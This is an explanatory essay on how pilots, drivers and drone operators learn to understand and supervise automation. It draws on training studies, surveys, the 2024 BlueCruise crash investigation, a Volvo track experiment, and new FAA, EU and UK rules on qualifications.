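The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that investigators had identified some lack of knowledge in more than 40% of the accidents it reviewed. Its interviews with trainers suggest this is because courses taught pilots which buttons to press on a flight that goes to plan, but spent little time on how the automation works or what to do when the aircraft has left its intended path. Courses also rarely covered subtle or partial failures. Many instructors had never learned how to teach the logic behind the modes and said they would benefit from learning this.

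Pilots gave a similar account in a Boeing survey that the report cites. In their first six months on their current aircraft type, 61% repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system, and only 25% said that training had prepared them adequately. It took 62% of them between three months and a year of airline flying to feel comfortable with the system. These are pilots' own judgements, and a pilot can feel comfortable with a system without understanding it. But pilots who learn on the job learn only from the situations that happen to arise, and they do so with passengers on board.

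More hours of training would not necessarily help. One airline told the working group that it trained its pilots for far longer than the rules required, but the pilots still had trouble understanding some systems.

An airline outside the United States reordered its course so that trainees first learned to control the flight path by hand, then achieved the same paths with the simpler autopilot modes, and finally with the more automated ones. The airline compared how these trainees and pilots from a more traditional course dealt with automation surprises and with an aircraft that had strayed from its path. The pilots who had started with manual flight anticipated and recognised problems better, and stepped in much sooner and more appropriately.

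A plausible explanation is that someone who has flown a descent by hand knows what thrust, speed and angle to expect, and can see that something is wrong without remembering what a particular mode does. The result agrees with Kessel and Wickens's finding that people who had controlled a system by hand later monitored it better. The working group thought the approach was promising and deserved more research, and noted that Airbus had proposed something similar for the A350.

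This one study is not strong evidence, though. The working group does not report how many pilots took part or how large the difference between the groups was. It says that the study had limitations and that its results cannot be generalised to the industry. The account also doesn't rule out that the difference came from keener instructors or more practice on the new course.

### Calling out modes and expecting them

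Some airlines require mode callouts to ensure that someone has read the display. The working group compared this with what happened on ordinary flights, using records from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and write down how crews deal with problems and errors.

Crews who made the correct callouts and cross-checks still became confused about modes, and their aircraft went off course. The crews who avoided confusion anticipated what the automation would do. They knew more about it than their airline's procedures required, and they discussed what a mode would do before selecting it. Several airlines said they had overemphasised mode awareness and neglected the aircraft's flight path.

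Pilots call out a mode change after it happens, and they can read out a mode's name without knowing what the mode does. A pilot who has said beforehand that the aircraft should start descending at a certain point will notice when it doesn't, whatever the display shows. This is not a reason to abandon callouts, which may still help crews who would otherwise not look at the display.

The audit evidence is limited because nobody assigned crews at random to anticipate or not. Crews who brief thoroughly may also be more experienced or less rushed, and observers may credit a crew with foresight more readily when the flight has gone well. Observers rated anticipation highly when they saw it but rarely marked a crew down for its absence, which they regarded as normal. An airline could therefore pass all its checks with crews who seldom think ahead of the automation.

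### Skills that fade

Airline pilots spent most of their time monitoring systems instead of flying by hand, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Some airlines told their pilots to use the automation as much as possible because it flies more precisely and reduces workload. This leaves the simulator as the main place to practise flying without it, but sessions there are already full of manoeuvres that regulations require.

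Trainers told the working group that manual flying skills were eroding. Some pilots said that they lacked confidence in their own flying and felt more comfortable leaving a difficult situation to the automation, which gives them even less practice. The group also noted that the skill of flying by looking out of the window fades more slowly than the skill of flying on instruments.

An experiment published in 2014 suggests that pilots' mental skills fade more than their manual skills. Stephen Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display,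 working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. The experiment did not follow the same pilots over time, so it can't show how quickly their skills declined. But the results fit Bainbridge's argument that operators lose knowledge as well as manual skill.

An occasional landing by hand is not enough practice for a supervisor, because it exercises hand-flying, the skill that Casner's pilots had mostly kept. Supervisors also need to practise separately how to recognise a failed instrument and work out where the aircraft ought to be, which the rule on recent take-offs and landings does not require.

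Regulators have been quicker to recognise the problem than to write binding rules about it. In 2022 the FAA published a non-binding advisory circular that recommended airlines train pilots in managing the flight path and give them chances to fly by hand. A working paper submitted to ICAO (2019) had proposed that countries act to reduce dependence on automation, and that a new panel on training and licensing develop recommendations for maintaining manual skills. ICAO set up the panel, but Straume (2026), in *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*, still listed automation dependency and possible remedies among the subjects under review.

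## What do drivers understand of their cars' automation?

Airline pilots take a course and pass a practical test before they supervise an autopilot with passengers on board. Driver assistance also needs constant supervision, but most users neither seek nor receive formal instruction. They learn mainly by trial and error, according to *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025). Surveys and road studies show that this leaves gaps in their understanding.

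### Owners who do not know what they own

Some people do not know which features their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 Americans who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. They included only models whose makers list both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard equipment. Of the owners, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance. Most were confident in their answers.

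Every car in the sample should have had both features, so the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of relying on a feature the car lacks. Owners who were right and confident tended to have used the feature, received clear feedback from the car, or heard about the feature from a dealer. Those who were wrong or unsure often said they lacked information or had never tried the feature.

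Drivers are also poor judges of how much they understand. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, and reported the results in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Drivers who had bought their cars new rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control and lane centring higher than drivers who had bought used cars did. But the two groups did equally well when tested, and both showed only a moderate understanding. The respondents came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so they may not be typical of all drivers. Still, the mismatch between new-car buyers' ratings and their test results is a reason to distrust surveys that only ask people whether they understand.

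Almost three-quarters of the buyers had tried to learn about the adaptive cruise control in their main car, mostly by driving with it or reading the manual. People who borrow or rent a car have less chance to do either. Borrowers were about twice as likely as renters to have had someone talk to them about these features, but few in either group had.

### Names and hands

A driver assistance system's name can suggest what it does before anyone has driven the car. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a survey that gave people the names of such systems without their makers. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", 33% while using "ProPILOT Assist" and 27% while using "Super Cruise". Only Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving, and only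 on certain roads. The names had therefore led some people to overestimate Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist, and others to underestimate Super Cruise.

In a later survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision (Automotive Fleet, *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*). Many of these people had presumably never used such a system, so owners might understand them better.

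Owners make similar mistakes, though. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan vehicles who used driver assistance at least sometimes. Many owners whose system required hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods, while some owners of hands-free systems thought they could not.

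Wrongly letting go of the wheel can be dangerous, whereas needlessly holding it loses the owner only some convenience. Some people go further than letting go. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a 2022 survey of regular users of Autopilot, Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist. Many reported having to take over suddenly because the car did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they should not have been.

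### Is the car still steering?

Between August 2023 and March 2024, Mueller and colleagues surveyed owners of Ford, Nissan, Tesla and GM cars about what lane centring does when the driver steers towards one side of the lane, for example to give a lorry more room. Most owners of all four makes thought that their system stayed on. The Ford and Nissan systems did at the time, but the Tesla and GM systems stopped steering. GM's started again only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and the system could detect the lane lines.

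A Tesla or GM owner with this belief might pass the lorry, let go of the wheel and expect the car to steer. Some researchers have argued that switching the steering off whenever the driver steers avoids mode confusion, because the car and the driver never steer together. But this prevents confusion only if drivers know the car has stopped steering. The owners' answers suggest many would have to learn this from the display.

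To enter the survey, people had to find three things on a picture of an instrument display: the set speed, whether the system had detected a vehicle ahead, and whether it was helping to steer. Half of the 2,982 people who took this test failed it. Some of them may have exaggerated their experience to take part, so this is not a failure rate for owners. But if many of them did use these systems, the survey understates drivers' confusion by excluding them.

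The display may also signal a change only by removing something. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* explains that the lane lines may vanish from the display when a car's cameras lose the lane markings. The blank window in Palmer's altitude case was the same kind of signal. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (August 2025) asked manufacturers to give more obvious alerts when these features switch off.

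Drivers can also switch off automated steering by accident. Some systems detect hands on the wheel by sensing a slight turning force, and a driver who applies too much force takes over the steering. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard not to disengage Tesla's Autopilot while trying to get the car to detect both hands on the wheel.

Surveys record what people believe when they are not driving, but Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, watched 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a public road in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, driver assistance and Level 3 automated driving, which was actually done by a hidden driver in the back seat. Participants first had a short introduction, modelled on what a buyer might hear when collecting a new car.

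In a study by Kim and colleagues, some of the sixteen participants switched off the driver assistance without meaning to. Others were unsure which mode they were in, particularly after leaving Level 3, even though the car announced its modes with a display and sounds. A study of sixteen people in an unfamiliar car cannot show how often owners make these mistakes. But adding a more capable mode can make it harder for drivers to keep track of a less capable one. In an earlier comparison that Kim and colleagues cite, drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between driver assistance and Level 3 than when they had driver assistance alone.

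### Two crashes with BlueCruise

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. Eight days later, also at night, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72. The drivers of all three stationary cars died. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system, in hands-free mode. In both crashes, the vehicle in front of the Ford swerved out of the lane moments before the impact, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

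The investigation, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), explains why a driver might have expected the car to slow down. BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, whose response to a vehicle ahead depends on the Ford's own speed and on whether the sensors have ever detected the other vehicle moving:

| Vehicle ahead | Ford travelling below 65 mph | Ford travelling above 65 mph |
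|---|---|---|
| Sensors have detected it moving | Designed to slow down | Designed to slow down |
| Sensors have never detected it moving | May slow down, if the sensors are confident that it is a hazard | Designed not to slow down |

Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and unnecessary braking at high speed endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that adaptive cruise control is not a system for avoiding crashes, but it does not mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit.

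Experience could easily teach drivers the wrong rule. On slower roads, a driver may see the car stop behind stationary traffic many times. On a motorway, the car can slow for a queue if it has detected the queue's cars moving. The rule "the car brakes for stopped vehicles" is then right nearly every time, until the driver comes upon a vehicle on a motorway that was already stationary. Javaux thought that a condition drops out of a pilot's mental model in the same way, but these drivers never had the opportunity to learn the condition from the manual.

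The Fords also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system meant to stop the car when the driver does not. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems based on cameras and radar to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.

Ignorance of the limit was not the main cause of the crashes, however. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, had probably been using a phone, and was travelling about 27 miles an hour over the speed limit in a work zone. The NTSB again cited overreliance, along with misuse of the system. Drivers cannot use even accurate knowledge about stationary vehicles if they are not watching the road.

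Misunderstanding may still have contributed indirectly, since people are more willing to look away if they believe the car will cope. The NTSB's finding of overreliance is consistent with this, but a person can also look away out of habit or boredom while knowing that it is unsafe. The San Antonio crash is better evidence than the Philadelphia crash, because alcohol alone might explain much of what happened in Philadelphia.

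An attentive driver with the wrong rule would also have been in danger. At 75 miles an hour, a driver who saw the Honda and waited two seconds for their own car to brake would have travelled about 67 metres in that time.

The NTSB made six new recommendations, none of which calls for driver training. The agency asked for better crash data, federal guidelines for driver assistance, and systems that detect when a driver is not paying attention. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is engaged and to limit speeding.

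### What drivers remember from a description

Teaching affects what drivers believe about a system, at least for a time. In an experiment published in 2013, the psychologists Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. One was correct, one left out the system's potential problems, and one included problems that never occurred. Each participant then drove a 56-kilometre motorway route in a simulator three times over six weeks.

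With use, the drivers' mental models converged on the correct description. Drivers who had been accurately warned about the problems still trusted the system more and more. Those who had heard nothing about them lost trust when the problems occurred and did not regain it within the six weeks.

Drivers in Beggiato and Krems's study tended to forget problems they had read about but not experienced. This is better evidence for Javaux's account than Sarter and Woods's pilots could provide, because Beggiato and Krems knew what each participant had been told at the start. It also suggests that a manual is a poor way to teach rare limitations, such as one that matters only when a stationary car blocks a motorway lane. However, some of what the drivers forgot was false, so they would have forgotten imaginary limitations as well as real ones.

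The AAA Foundation has supported research on whether a strong mental model improves driving, not just test scores. Mohammad and colleagues cite 2021 work by John Gaspar and colleagues, which found that drivers with accurate models can keep safer distances and respond faster in some situations. They add that these benefits are not consistent across levels of automation. They also cite a 2020 study of everyday driving in which people who were confident but misinformed about their driver assistance made more lapses and errors. People who knew little about it, and were usually aware of that, instead drove in riskier ways. Lessons that raise drivers' confidence without correcting their mistakes could therefore do harm.

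There is also some direct evidence from several studies, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained drivers. In all of this work, though, better average results don't show how many trained drivers would still fail in an emergency.

### A bag in the road

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), engineers and psychologists at Volvo tested this on a track. They had 76 drivers supervise a car that steered itself and kept its distance behind another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The car almost never went wrong. The drivers could take over at any time by steering or braking, and a reminder appeared if they looked away from the road too much.

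After half an hour, the drivers briefly saw an obstacle from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. It was either a full rubbish bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The vehicle in front then hid it again until that vehicle swerved, when the obstacle was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning.

Sixteen of the drivers had read a two-page manual, which told them to supervise continuously and described the car's limitations. The other 60 had attended a half-hour class, most of them between a day and two weeks earlier. The class taught them that the car could not detect objects on the road and showed them a video of a situation where the driver had to brake or steer around one. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got reminders if they let go.

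| Preparation | Obstacle | Hands on the wheel required | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Balloon car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Balloon car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. Inattention at the last moment cannot explain these crashes. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analyzed the same drives more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 who crashed braked, and about a third of them never put a hand on the wheel.

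Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Those already holding it did not start to steer any earlier than the others.

### Knowing the rule and expecting to need it

Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although they had read or heard that it might not. Victor and colleagues explain this by saying that a person can know a limitation and still make the wrong prediction when it matters.

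Just after the class, a driver could have correctly answered a question about whether the car would avoid an object in the road. On the track, the driver saw a bag and had to predict, without being prompted, what the car would do in the next three seconds. The driver could draw on the class, taken up to two weeks earlier, and on the previous half hour, in which the car had taken every bend and kept its distance without help. For many drivers, the recent experience apparently counted for more.

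This goes beyond the failure of recall that Sarter and Woods called inert knowledge. Some of Victor's drivers watched the obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it. They knew they had to intervene if the car did not, but they did not expect to have to this time, and they realized their mistake too late to act.

The timing of the drivers' reactions supports this. Pipkorn and colleagues grouped the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Drivers with high and low trust first looked surprised at about the same time, between seven and eight seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none were among the 26 with low trust or the four in between.

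The drivers gave these ratings after the event, which weakens them as evidence. Someone who has just driven into a bag may say "I trusted the car" because it is an easy explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

Attention was also relevant. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also seemed to show surprise later than those who did not, although this difference could have been due to chance. A driver who has been watching the traffic ahead closely may notice sooner that the car is not slowing, whatever they expected at first.

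### What the track could not show

The experiment does not show that the instructions were useless, because Victor and colleagues had no comparison group that faced the same obstacle without any explanation of the car's limits. In an earlier trial, they gave 30 drivers only brief, general instructions, but the car braked by itself, and only one driver steered before it did. If the car had not braked, perhaps many more than 28% would have crashed.

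The comparison between the manual and the class is also weak. Among drivers who encountered the bag without having to hold the wheel, 5 of 16 with the manual and 4 of 15 with the class hit it. These groups are too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the class. Still, more than a quarter of drivers were unprepared for the limitation even after a clear, recent explanation of exactly that limitation.

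More or fewer drivers might crash on a real road. All the participants worked for Volvo and may have trusted its cars more than other people would. Staff sat in the car with them, there was no other traffic, and the rubbish bag and balloon were not very frightening. A few drivers said they had assumed a test would be safe. On the other hand, the reminders kept their eyes on the road more than many real drivers manage, and they had driven for only half an hour, whereas an owner may have driven for a year without a serious failure.

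In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, a vehicle also swerved to reveal something stationary, but at much higher speeds. Both of those drivers were distracted, while Victor's were mostly watching. A sudden reveal is therefore dangerous to a driver who is looking away and to one who is watching but expects the car to act.

Later experiments have also found delayed responses. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent simulator study, drivers responded later to hazards and had less time to spare when supervising hands-free driver assistance than when driving themselves. Most anticipated the hazards when driving manually. The study compared driving with supervising and did not test whether instruction would narrow the gap.

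Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) reviewed influential studies of automation in several fields and found that fewer than about 5% recommended removing the supervisor's job. Around half recommended reinforcing good habits through methods such as training, rewards or selection, and about 70% or more recommended supporting people's mental models and other mental processes.

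### Learning from failures

If half an hour of faultless driving can outweigh a lesson, frequent small failures might reinforce it. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that when several new cars were tested in heavy traffic, something notable went wrong every 9.1 minutes on average, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of these events. At that rate, a driver would see about three such events in a half-hour commute.

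But they would mostly learn about other problems. The most common failure in AAA's tests was a poor response to a vehicle cutting in, followed by poor lane centring. Drivers who experience these failures don't learn how the car responds to a stationary vehicle on an open motorway. Victor and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that drivers would apply what they learned from one failure to another. Halfway through their drive, the 16 participants who had read the manual experienced a fault in which the car drifted into the next lane. Six of them did nothing about it, and fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

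Training could instead show drivers the particular failures that matter, but only if they take it. Greatbatch and colleagues tested whether drivers would do so by asking people to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route using its driver assistance. They told participants that the car was a prototype under study. Half could watch a training video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat, and nobody told them to use any of these materials.

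More than 80% of the drivers who had the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and most seemed to pay attention. They were more likely to report using the lessons than the video or the flip-book. This is encouraging because the lessons reached people who had not asked to be taught. But drivers in a study may be more obliging than owners on their way to work, and the researchers had chosen a quiet route and safe places to start each lesson.

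Dealers could do some of the teaching, but the evidence about them conflicts. In Greatbatch and colleagues' focus groups, owners liked to learn in the car but rejected the idea of a demonstration by someone such as a dealer. In Mohammad and colleagues' survey, owners who knew which features were in their car often credited a dealer's explanation. In Mason and colleagues' survey, 92% of respondents said they would want to learn about driver assistance when buying a new car, and 73% when buying a used one. Fewer were interested when renting or borrowing a car.

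Greatbatch and colleagues measured whether drivers used the lessons, but not whether they understood the system better or drove more safely afterwards. An in-car lesson could let a driver feel the automated steering switch off on a straight, empty road, but could not safely have the driver approach a stationary car at 70 miles an hour. Airlines use simulators to practise similarly dangerous failures. A comparable test for drivers would surprise them with one in a simulator, weeks after the lesson, and check whether they still waited for the car to brake.

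## Does more automation lower the qualification required?

A driver can buy a car that steers itself and use it the same day on a licence earned twenty years earlier, while an airline pilot has to qualify again for each type of aircraft. The requirements for light aircraft, drones and driverless cars fall between these two, and regulators have been writing new rules for all three since about 2021. Those rules sometimes require less of people as machines do more. More often, they require less skill at flying or driving but more knowledge of one particular machine, or they let an employer decide whether a person is competent.

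Automation can make a qualification unnecessary when it leaves the pilot with hardly anything to supervise. On some light aeroplanes the angle of the propeller blades can change in flight, which works a little like changing gear in a car. Sport pilots, who hold a basic American licence for light aircraft, need extra training and an instructor's signed endorsement of their proficiency to fly an aeroplane whose blade angle they set by hand. They need neither if the propeller adjusts itself, according to a draft of the FAA's *Pilot Certification and Operations for Sport Pilots*. The FAA wants the endorsement because pilots can make mistakes with the manual control, and an automatic propeller removes that control. An autopilot also takes work away from the pilot, but somebody still has to know what it is doing.

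### Light aircraft with simplified controls

On 24 July 2025 the FAA published a rule on light aircraft, Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC), which created a designation for aircraft with "simplified flight controls". According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, such an aircraft must be able to control its flight path automatically and prevent loss of control in likely circumstances, whatever the pilot does. The pilot of a conventional helicopter works two levers and a pair of pedals at once, and moving one usually means adjusting the others. In a simplified helicopter, the pilot might just indicate a direction and a height, and a computer would do the rest.

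Pilots at any level can fly these aircraft, but they need training and an endorsement for each make and model. The FAA sets no minimum number of hours for this training and leaves the instructor to judge when the pilot is ready. What else a pilot needs depends on what they can already fly:

| Pilot's starting point | Aircraft the pilot wants to fly | What the pilot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified on conventional helicopters | A simplified helicopter | Training and an endorsement for that model |
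| Beginner | A simplified helicopter | Training and a practical test; the certificate then covers only that model |
| Qualified on one simplified helicopter | A different simplified helicopter | Training and an endorsement for the new model |
| Qualified on one simplified helicopter | A conventional helicopter | A practical test in a conventional helicopter |
| Qualified on one simplified helicopter | A simplified aeroplane | A practical test in a simplified aeroplane |

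Beginners can qualify with less flying. Sport pilots could not fly helicopters before MOSAIC. Now they can fly simplified ones after 30 hours in helicopters, at least 15 of them in training, while a private pilot's certificate for helicopters normally takes at least 40 hours. The automation does not explain all of this reduction, because a sport pilot can carry only one passenger and cannot carry passengers or goods for pay.

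Hours flown in a simplified helicopter also do not count towards the 35 hours as pilot in command required for a commercial helicopter certificate. The FAA makes an exception for people who take the private pilot's test in a simplified aircraft, but not for higher certificates. It argues that a pilot who relies on automation does not gain the same experience as one who flies with conventional controls. It also expects the skills needed to differ significantly from one simplified model to the next.

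A pilot can need less training to fly a first simplified aircraft and still be less prepared for a second. Much of what a pilot learns in one conventional helicopter applies to all of them, because the same physics governs how they respond. But manufacturers choose the modes and limits of their automation, so what a pilot learns about one system may not apply to another. Airlines have the same problem when altitude capture works differently on two aircraft types, and they address it through type ratings and differences training.

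Training on a new kind of aircraft depends heavily on the manufacturer. Nobody is an experienced instructor on it yet, so the manufacturer's own pilots will teach the first instructors, who will teach everyone else. If the manufacturer leaves a function out of that first course, as Boeing left MCAS out of its manuals, those instructors will not know to teach it. An examiner may not catch the omission either, because pilots who already hold the right rating need only the instructor's endorsement.

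MOSAIC also allows a supervisor who has never done the job by hand, which is what Bainbridge worried about. The airline that started trainees on manual flight found that they handled surprises better, but they were learning to supervise aircraft that they could take over. If a simplified helicopter has no manual controls, hand-flying practice cannot help its pilot recover from a failure, though it might still help the pilot notice that something is wrong. The FAA has kept some hand-flying experience among teachers by requiring holders of the full instructor's certificate to have taken their first instructor's test in an aircraft with conventional controls.

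Nobody can yet check these arguments against accidents. The rules for pilots took effect on 22 October 2025, and the rules for certifying the aircraft took effect on 24 July 2026. In an early 2026 briefing, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, the FAA stated that no aircraft had the designation and that it had not determined what simplified controls would look like.

### Drones without certified pilots

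An American who flies a drone commercially today normally needs a remote pilot certificate under the FAA's Part 107 rules. Applicants must pass a written test on subjects such as airspace and weather, but the FAA does not test how well they fly. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, and flying it farther requires a waiver or other special permission.

On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) published a proposal that would make such long flights routine. The new rules, Part 108, would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). According to *Get FAA Part 108 Ready* (2026), a guide from the drone training company USI, the drones would fly on automated controls, and the FAA would not allow direct manual control with a handheld joystick. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators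 would watch the aircraft and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate, according to the FAA's fact sheet.

The agency argued that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). It added that the industry relies on technology partly because a drone has no one on board who can take over.

Flight coordinators would still have to learn a good deal. The proposal lists 19 general training subjects, which apply to each person according to their role, and 12 more on the particular make and model. The general subjects include operating several aircraft at once, recovering an aircraft when a flight goes wrong, and assigning and transferring control, which is what the crew of the John S. McCain got wrong. The model-specific subjects include emergencies and what the aircraft does when it loses its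 radio link. Coordinators would also need supervised experience on the model they watch. In some ways this is more than a remote pilot has to show now:

| Requirement | Remote pilot (Part 107, in force) | Flight coordinator (Part 108, proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Written test set by the FAA | Yes | No |
| Experience on the model | None | 5 hours, then 5 hours in every 12 months |
| Training on the model | None | 12 subjects |
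| Refresher training | Every 24 months | Every 24 months |
| Who decides that the person is competent | The FAA, through its test | The operator |

The content thus moves closer to what a supervisor needs, but the outside check on the individual disappears.

A coordinator who trains for five hours will see normal flights but probably few failures. The proposal would have manufacturers test each design for at least 150 flight hours without certain kinds of failure. A design that has such a failure once every 50 hours on average would still pass that test about one time in 20. A coordinator who trained on it for five hours would have about a 90% chance of not seeing the failure. Operators who want their coordinators to practise handling a failure will have to stage one.

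Manufacturers would also help decide how much supervision there is. An operator would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. By default each coordinator would watch one aircraft, but the FAA could accept a method for watching more, up to a limit set by the manufacturer. A manufacturer knows its aircraft best, but it also has a commercial reason to set a high limit, which lets its customers employ fewer people. Watching ten drones also takes a different skill from watching one, because the coordinator has to notice which of the ten needs attention and remember what state it was in.

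### Who checks the operator?

*Beyond Line of Sight*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, says Part 108 would shift the compliance burden "from individual pilots to the operator organization". CSIS thinks this better reflects how companies already run drone programmes. A good argument for the shift is that a national written test can't cover the lost-link behaviour of every drone on the market, but an operator that flies only two models can teach both thoroughly. An operator can also revise its training course the week after an incident, which a regulator can rarely do.

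Airlines also train their own pilots, but those pilots have already passed government tests, and the FAA approves the airline's course. Under Part 108, only some operators would need the FAA to accept their training programme. These are the operators with an operating certificate, which is required for larger operations or flights over densely populated areas. They would also have to name someone to certify that staff are proficient, and the FAA would run tests before they began flying and when they wanted a coordinator to watch more aircraft. Operators with a simpler permit would have to train people in the listed subjects, but would not need a separate programme accepted by the FAA. A permit could cover a delivery company with almost 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each.

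The dividing line depends largely on what would happen if a drone fell on someone. That is a sensible way to decide how reliable the aircraft must be, but a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. A drone that changes mode without a clear signal is just as confusing over a field as over a suburb. CSIS similarly criticizes the proposal for basing some requirements for avoiding other aircraft on how many people live below, since a lightly populated area can have a lot of low-flying aircraft.

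Several groups wanted a common standard. Pilot Institute, which sells drone courses, told the FAA that companies could create minimal training programmes and turn out poorly educated staff. According to DroneXL, it pointed out that aircraft dispatchers, who help plan and follow airline flights from the ground, need a certificate and 200 hours of training. It recommended that flight coordinators hold the present remote pilot certificate with an added rating for autonomous flights out of sight. Pilot Institute has an interest in keeping the present test because it teaches people to pass it. But the pilots' association AOPA (2025) published the shared concerns of aviation groups that asked for much the same thing, either standard licences or a defined training standard for every operator. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* also includes lighter training among the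 objections, although the fiercest argument was about whether crewed aircraft should ever have to give way to drones.

The comparison with dispatchers is suggestive but weak. Dispatchers share responsibility for flights with passengers on board, while most drones under the proposal would carry parcels or cameras. The comparison shows how differently the same agency treats two jobs in which people on the ground oversee flights, but it doesn't show that a coordinator needs anywhere near 200 hours.

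Another objection, made in the University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky*, is that the proposal assumes almost complete autonomy and overlooks how people and drones work together. In its example, a drone searches a wildfire along a preset grid while someone keeps adjusting the flight as firefighters on the ground call in. The proposal does allow a coordinator to control the aircraft and send it commands. But an operator who treats coordinators only as monitors may not train them enough for such a mission, in which they make decisions every few minutes.

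The final version may settle some of these points, but any requirement in the proposal could change until the FAA publishes it. AVweb reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House office that reviews federal regulations had received the final version on 10 July and was still reviewing it. The FAA had until 7 December to issue it.

### Tests for recreational drone users

People who fly small drones for fun in the United States must pass a free online safety test. They see which answers are wrong and can correct them, so everyone who finishes passes. In the European Union, most people who fly a drone heavier than 250 grams take online training and a test of 40 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 75%. Britain's test has the same number of questions and the same pass mark.

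Tests like these mainly teach the rules that apply to every drone, such as where people may fly and how far to stay from others, and are much less useful for learning how one product's automation behaves. Many consumer drones, for example, climb to a preset height and fly back to where they took off when they lose their radio link. This works well over an open field, but a drone under a bridge or a tree will fly straight up into it. Some models let the user choose a different response, such as hovering or landing, so the right answer depends on a setting that a national test can't account for.

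Part 108 would add a recreational permit for flights out of sight. The permit would allow one drone of up to 55 pounds to fly as far as 10 nautical miles from the flight coordinator, but not over the most densely populated areas. Pilot Institute notes that the holder would not need five hours of experience with the drone model, an operations supervisor or an operations manual. A hobbyist could therefore start with less practice than a delivery company employee supervising a drone of the same weight. The employee may be responsible for more flights, but the hobbyist has no colleague to ask when the drone behaves unexpectedly.

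### Drivers who may stop watching

Road rules have to cover people who drive for only part of a journey. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls such a person a "user-in-charge". While an authorised automated driving feature is engaged, they are not criminally responsible for how the car drives. They must still be fit to drive and hold a licence, because the car can require them to take over within a set period. After that period, they are responsible for the driving again. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

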